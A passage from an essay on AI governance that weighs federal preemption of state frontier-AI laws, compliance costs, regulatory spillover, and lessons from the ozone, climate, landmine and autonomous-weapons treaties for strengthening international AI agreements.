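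The most serious attempt came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets.

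LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee in July, with no later action by September. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible.

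### Would one national rule be better?

The sponsors' main argument, as the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents it, is that the bill would give developers clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. A national law would also settle a question of democracy, because California's rules affect a model that people in Ohio use, although nobody in Ohio voted for the legislators who wrote them. And a common rule helps most with risks that cross state borders, as a frontier model's worst risks would.

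For frontier developers, though, state rules still differ little. California and New York use nearly the same definitions, and a company that sends both states a report within 72 hours meets both deadlines. State laws on how businesses use AI, including in hiring, differ more, and smaller companies have to follow them too. The FRONTIER Act would preserve those laws and remove the part of the patchwork that is easiest to comply with.

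The case against a weak national ceiling is strong. The 2025 moratorium would have frozen state rules for ten years without setting a federal rule. The FRONTIER Act is a much better bargain, because it requires annual audits and lets the government stop a dangerous model, which neither California nor New York does. But if Congress sets the wrong audit standard, no state could require a better one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the act overrides state rules and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

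Trahan's office offered a partial answer when it defended the June draft. It said state attorneys general could enforce the federal rule, so enforcement could continue even if the federal agency was inactive (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026)). That would protect against weak enforcement, but it would not fix a mistake in the rule itself.

A federal floor would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal rule. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal rule allowed 15 days but covered every loss of control. It would be hard to say which protected people more.

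### What has anyone measured about costs?

Most published figures for compliance costs are forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* discusses California's official estimate that its rules on automated decisions would cost $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. The state assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour.

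*SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a unified framework for Canada, used data from 15 organisations there. Assessing one AI system separately for each jurisdiction took 192 to 256 person-hours, across an average of four jurisdictions. About 60 to 70 percent of the documents' content overlapped. If the work overlapped to the same degree, doing the shared part once would save roughly half the hours. That saving is a real benefit of common rules, but the sample is small and the figures support the framework the paper promotes.

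The other is a single audit of a chatbot under the EU AI Act, which took 72 hours by hand. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reports that automated checks found the same problems in 18 hours, including 14 hours of human review. If time savings like this are common, software could remove much of the work of complying with a patchwork of rules without changing any laws.

No published study appears to have measured the cost of complying with SB 53, but it is probably small for the companies the law mainly covers. Ten full-time compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6 percent of $500 million in annual revenue. The cost argument is stronger for a small company that has to follow different hiring rules in several states.

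### Do companies apply the strictest rule everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating this as proof that the rules deserve to spread. The objection is right, because a company may adopt a poor rule everywhere to save money.

The best recent measurement comes from *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), a study of 525 globally popular websites, each visited from ten countries. Only 28 percent showed cookie banners in all ten. The sites made about half as many connections to trackers when visited from EU countries as they did when visited from elsewhere. Most of them could evidently treat Europeans differently, so the law protected people inside the EU much more than people outside it, an effect Yu and colleagues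 call a "Brussels shield".

A frontier model is harder to split into regional versions. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, and a test for bioweapon risks gives the same result in Paris and Chicago. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the EU's code and California's SB 53 both rely on company safety frameworks, so work done to comply with one can help a company comply with the other. But several developers had frameworks before either existed, so it is hard to credit the EU or California with this shared approach.

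There is little sign that the AI Act has spread among smaller developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public record of Hugging Face up to early September 2026, including more than 4 million project descriptions and 73 million descriptions of changes. Only about 1,500 records mentioned the Act, and most of these were about who was responsible for complying rather than how anyone had complied. This is weak evidence about conduct, because developers can comply without mentioning a law and much of the Act doesn't apply to them. But it suggests that few of them think their users need to hear about the Act.

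### Do they leave instead?

Executives have often warned that strict rules would drive AI companies out of Europe, including in open letters that *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Nobody seems to have counted how many left. Cases of companies withholding models from Europe are better documented. For example, when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly, though they could still use products built on them.

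Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the EU's data protection law led about a third of them to disappear, while the number of new apps fell by half. The estimate can't be applied to frontier developers, which have more to lose by abandoning a large market, but it is a more relevant warning for small companies that adapt AI models.

Moving its offices wouldn't do much to help a developer escape the American laws. New York's law covers any developer that offers a frontier model in the state, wherever its headquarters are. A company is more likely to stay and look for a way around the text, for example by trying to keep its training just below 10²⁶ operations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this kind of behavior "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion, and argues that the EU AI Act's high costs and heavy fines encourage it.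 On Hugging Face, some developers state that their model is not the kind the Act covers, and many of them may be right.

### Do governments copy what works?

Governments often copy each other's rules, but not necessarily because they have seen them work. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law, SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise that followed, which used much of the Californian text. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, so New York can't have known whether California's law worked.

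Developers benefited from having two similar laws instead of two conflicting ones. Researchers could also learn from the remaining differences. In a few years, they could compare reports filed under New York's 72-hour deadline with those filed under California's 15-day deadline, or see whether audits find problems that company frameworks leave out. Much of the information is confidential, so the states would have to share it or publish summaries. Researchers will have little to compare if Congress overrides the laws first.

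### What carries over from banking

The banking record is more useful for deciding which parts of an AI rule countries should share than whether they should share one. Regulators could agree that every frontier developer must test its models and report serious incidents, but let countries require different tests. If every country accepted the same test for bioweapon risks, all developers would have a reason to train models to pass it, and a flaw in the test would affect them all, much as a wrong risk weight affected banks.

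However, different rules wouldn't guarantee different models. Frontier developers already use similar training methods and the same kinds of chips, just as banks had their own reasons to buy similar assets. The British finding was that foreign branches not covered by a stricter rule offset a third of its effect. That fraction doesn't apply to AI, because a law on AI sales can cover foreign developers too.

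Romano's idea of permitted departures has a rough American precedent. California may set stricter emission standards for new cars if the federal Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, which the agency must do unless it finds one of a few specific faults. Other states may then adopt California's standard. Congress could treat state AI laws the same way, which would at least settle who decides whether a law is stricter. But in June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol cars. Congress could likewise cancel a waiver for a state AI law.

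## Do weak first agreements grow stronger?

A weak common rule does less damage if it is only a first version. Some people would sign a weak AI agreement now and hope to tighten it later, and they usually cite the ozone treaty. Others would hold out for a better text because they expect governments to lose interest once they have signed something, and they can cite the climate agreements.

### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

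CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, its main requirement was that developed countries halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

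Governments tightened this limit twice in the next five years. The London text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reproduces, brought the halving forward to 1995. The Copenhagen dates come from *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*.

| Agreed at | CFC use allowed in developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
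| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 (apart from a few essential uses) |

The parties could move this quickly because the Protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment", which doesn't require a new treaty. They have to try for consensus first. If that failed, the original text, published by UNEP, allowed a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified. Adding a new chemical takes an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

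The London meeting used both procedures. The adjustments came into force in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The amendment took until 10 August 1992, according to HMSO's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The amendment also changed the voting rule, replacing the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and the rest, according to Likumi.lv's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. The parties have reportedly never needed to hold such a vote, but a government that expects to lose one has a good reason to compromise beforehand.

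The Montreal Protocol gives less support for starting with a weak agreement than it first appears to. It committed governments to halving the use of a profitable chemical, which went much further than anything in the AI summit declarations. The weak first agreement was the Vienna Convention. It gave governments a forum in which to negotiate, but news of the Antarctic ozone hole came just after it and may also explain the stronger agreement that followed.

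Several other factors also helped the Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and expected to sell the replacements. The ban on trade with outsiders gave countries a reason to join, and a fund set up in 1990 helped developing countries pay for the change. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the Protocol required it. Some of the tightening therefore probably formalized what governments and companies had already decided to do.

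### The gases that replaced CFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. HFC-134a, the usual replacement in car air conditioners, causes about 1,430 times as much warming over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

The parties had dealt quickly with an earlier group of substitutes, the HCFCs, which do some damage to ozone. IEA's *Montreal Protocol* records that governments brought these under control at Copenhagen in 1992. HFCs took much longer because they do no damage to ozone, which was the harm the Protocol addressed. Small island states and the North American governments proposed limits in 2009, but other governments, including India's, worried about the cost of another change of chemicals. The parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016, in the last of the five amendments that UNEP lists. Developed countries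 have until 2036 to cut their HFC use by 85 percent, and most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 percent.

The mistake did less harm than those figures suggest. CFC-12, the chemical that HFC-134a replaced, causes about 10,900 times as much warming per kilogram as carbon dioxide, so replacing a kilogram of it with HFC-134a still cut the warming by about 87 percent. The ozone layer is also recovering. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that it will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. But the parties lost years in which they could have moved to something better than HFCs.

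An AI treaty that limited only the computing power used for training could fail in a similar way. Developers might reach the same capabilities by using more computing power when models answer, and the treaty's figures would still suggest that it was working. Reviewers therefore need to be free to ask whether the treaty measures the right thing and whether members are meeting the targets.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

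Countries supported the ozone treaty for different reasons. Some governments feared skin cancer, some wanted the same rules for domestic and foreign chemical companies, and many developing countries wanted help with new technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle what to do and leave aside the principles they disagree about. Similarly, governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without settling where rights come from.

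The best theoretical argument for signing early is that parties can agree on practical measures without settling their deeper disagreements. People who worry about biased hiring tools and people who worry about engineered pandemics may never agree on which danger matters more, but both can support outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. The American and Chinese governments can both want a warning about a runaway AI agent without sharing a view of what AI is for. If negotiators had to resolve the deeper disagreements first, they might never get to the practical problems.

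The argument works only if the agreement is concrete. Governments with different motives can all accept a rule that developers run certain tests before release. If they agree only that developers should act responsibly, they still haven't settled what developers must do, or why. Most of the summit texts since 2023 are vague in this way.

Even a concrete agreement of this kind can be brittle. Suppose two governments promise to report AI incidents to each other, the first to avoid a war and the second to protect consumers. Both will think they have to report an attack on a bank, but if a chatbot gives thousands of people bad medical advice, only the second will think it has to report that. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better rule. It is best used as a stopgap for urgent problems, with a set date for returning to the disagreement.

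### First steps on climate

The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol planned to strengthen it in stages. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that industrialised countries were first to cut emissions by about 5 percent on average by 2008–12. Later agreements would lower the limits and bring in developing countries.

The Kyoto Protocol got weaker before it took effect. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded more credit for forests and other natural carbon stores before they would ratify. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still about 30 percent above its target. Barrett calculated that global emissions would keep rising even if every country joined Kyoto and complied. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second round, which was to run from 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating that round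 came into force on its last day, 31 December 2020.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government submits a new pledge every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last. In the final hours of negotiation, American officials noticed that under the draft, developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have needed Senate approval, which President Obama had little chance of getting. The other governments accepted the change. The United States left anyway in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. This is the strongest example for people who would hold out for stronger terms, because the weaker wording applied to every developed country and did not keep the United States in.

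But the pledges have become stronger. In 2015 the UN's environment programme estimated that they would lead to 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century. By 2025 its estimate was 2.3 to 2.5 degrees, though governments' policies still pointed to 2.8. The cost of solar power fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, so governments might have promised more even without an agreement. The five-year cycle gives them an occasion to promise more but puts little pressure on them. Only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges.

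Some experimental evidence supports the fear that a weak measure becomes an excuse for delay. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that Americans were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a painless measure that signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and told people how little the painless measure would achieve. Governments aren't survey respondents, but the result suggests that people who promote a weak AI agreement should be frank about how little it does.

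Harstad describes a different danger in a series of short agreements. A country that invests early in clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so in the next round the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. If it foresees this, it will invest less. Investment may fall so far that all the countries end up worse off than with no agreement. An AI developer might similarly put off making its models easier to inspect if it expected that doing so would lead to more inspections. A longer agreement reduces this problem but requires governments to set limits for a future they can't predict.

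Weak first agreements do better in another model. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, members take only partial account of one another's interests, and a small group can grow large over time. Under these conditions, broad, shallow, short-lived agreements do better than narrow, deep, longer-lasting ones. So theory doesn't settle the dispute, and much depends on whether members have to make expensive preparations between rounds.

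### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest AI has to a long negotiating record is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes as a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Ten years later, they were still asking experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

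Support for a treaty grew over this time. In September 2025, 42 countries said the experts' draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

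The parties met in Geneva three weeks later. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the week. Most governments wanted to "negotiate" a "protocol", meaning binding rules. By Thursday evening both words were in square brackets because some delegations wanted alternatives. At 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to that as well. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

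Experts have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

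The new mandate is slightly stronger than the one from 2023, because the experts are now to write an instrument rather than just elements of one. But that is very little progress for thirteen years of talks. The talks won over governments that were already fairly sympathetic, but not the United States or Russia, whose consent the procedure requires. Delay also makes a ban harder to agree on, because armies that come to depend on autonomous weapons will be less willing to give them up. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts.

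### How the landmine treaty avoided a veto

Governments faced the same obstacle with landmines in the 1990s. In May 1996, the parties to the weapons convention agreed by consensus on new limits that still allowed mines designed to kill or injure people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The rules for the final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, and the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban.

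Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The United States did not join but largely stopped using these mines. It had already banned their export in 1992.

Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too, and Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Casualties were back up to 5,757 in 2023, many of them in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. The United States approved a supply of mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty did a lot of good for two decades, but some members eventually left because they felt threatened by a major power that had never joined.

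After the Geneva meeting, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged governments in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) to take autonomous weapons "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The 163 votes in October suggest that a treaty could pass there. It would probably do less than the landmine treaty, because most armies could manage without landmines, whereas the United States, Russia and Israel are investing heavily in autonomy. It would still restrain its members and make the weapons less respectable. Nothing in the Geneva mandate stops governments from pursuing a treaty both there and in Geneva.

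Leaving the consensus forum looks less promising for frontier models than for landmines. Many countries had landmines to destroy, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would restrain few frontier developers.

### What went with strengthening, and does any AI agreement have it?

The table compares the treaties that governments meant to strengthen over time. The landmine treaty isn't in it because it began with a complete ban.

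| Feature | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | At least every four years | Regular | Every five years | EU code, at least every two years |
| A majority can tighten limits for everyone | Yes | No | No | The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold |
| Measurable targets | Yes | Yes | Each country sets its own | Reporting deadlines in the EU code |
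| Expiry dates | No | First targets ended in 2012 | New pledge every five years | The weapons experts' mandate ends in 2028 |
| Trade penalties | Yes | No | No | The EU can order a model off its market |
| Cheap substitutes | Within a few years | No | Increasingly | Unclear |
| Did it get stronger? | Greatly | Hardly | Somewhat | Too early to say |

We can't tell from three treaties how much each feature matters, especially since Montreal had nearly all of them. But Kyoto had reviews, numerical targets and an expiry date, and it barely grew stronger, so those three features are evidently not enough. The expiry date may even have hurt, because it gave reluctant countries a convenient time to stop. Montreal also had binding adjustments and trade penalties, and cheap substitutes became available soon after it began.

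Most of the AI examples come from the EU, which can make laws for its members and enforce them. Under the AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that number by itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. No agreement between the major AI powers has anything similar. The Council of Europe's treaty requires its parties to report regularly on what they have done, but an amendment takes effect only when all of them have accepted it. The Paris Call and the US-China channel have no real amendment procedure, though their participants could write another text.

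Montreal's original voting rule would be awkward to copy for AI because it would give the United States a veto. A majority would have to represent half of the world's AI computing power, and American companies own more than half. The United States may not join without that veto. In place of Montreal's trade ban, a treaty could reserve advanced chips for members, since few companies can make them. But the United States currently uses chip controls mainly to compete with China, which makes it harder to present them as a neutral penalty.

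Substitutes may matter most, and governments can promote their development before any treaty exists. If researchers found a way to make models reliably controllable at little extra cost, companies would have much less reason to resist a rule requiring it. A company that had developed the method might lobby for the rule, as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs.

### Can treaty reviews keep up with AI?

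Even the best environmental treaty would be too slow for AI if every change had to wait for a scheduled review. Suppose that AI capabilities, on some measure, double every six months. They would grow about 2.5-fold in the eight months that London's adjustments took to come into force, 18-fold in the 25 months that the amendment took, and 256-fold between two reviews four years apart.

Shipping has a faster way to amend its safety rules. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none came into force because each needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. The 1974 convention reversed the default, much as the WTO did with its rulings. Most technical amendments now take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant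 tonnage.

An AI treaty could put lasting duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents, in the main text, and put the thresholds and test methods in an annex that changes in this way. It could also require a meeting within weeks of a serious incident. Without that requirement, a body that meets every four years and held its review in spring 2026 might not have discussed that summer's break-in at Hugging Face until 2030. To stop governments from using the fast procedure to weaken the rules, the treaty could require a larger majority for loosening a limit than for tightening one.

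Fast procedures would make some governments more reluctant to join. Governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew which chemicals a majority could restrict. A government that accepted the same procedure for AI would be agreeing in advance to limits on models not yet built. It would probably demand a right to opt out, and the treaty would need to penalize members that used it, for example by restricting their access to the other members' markets.
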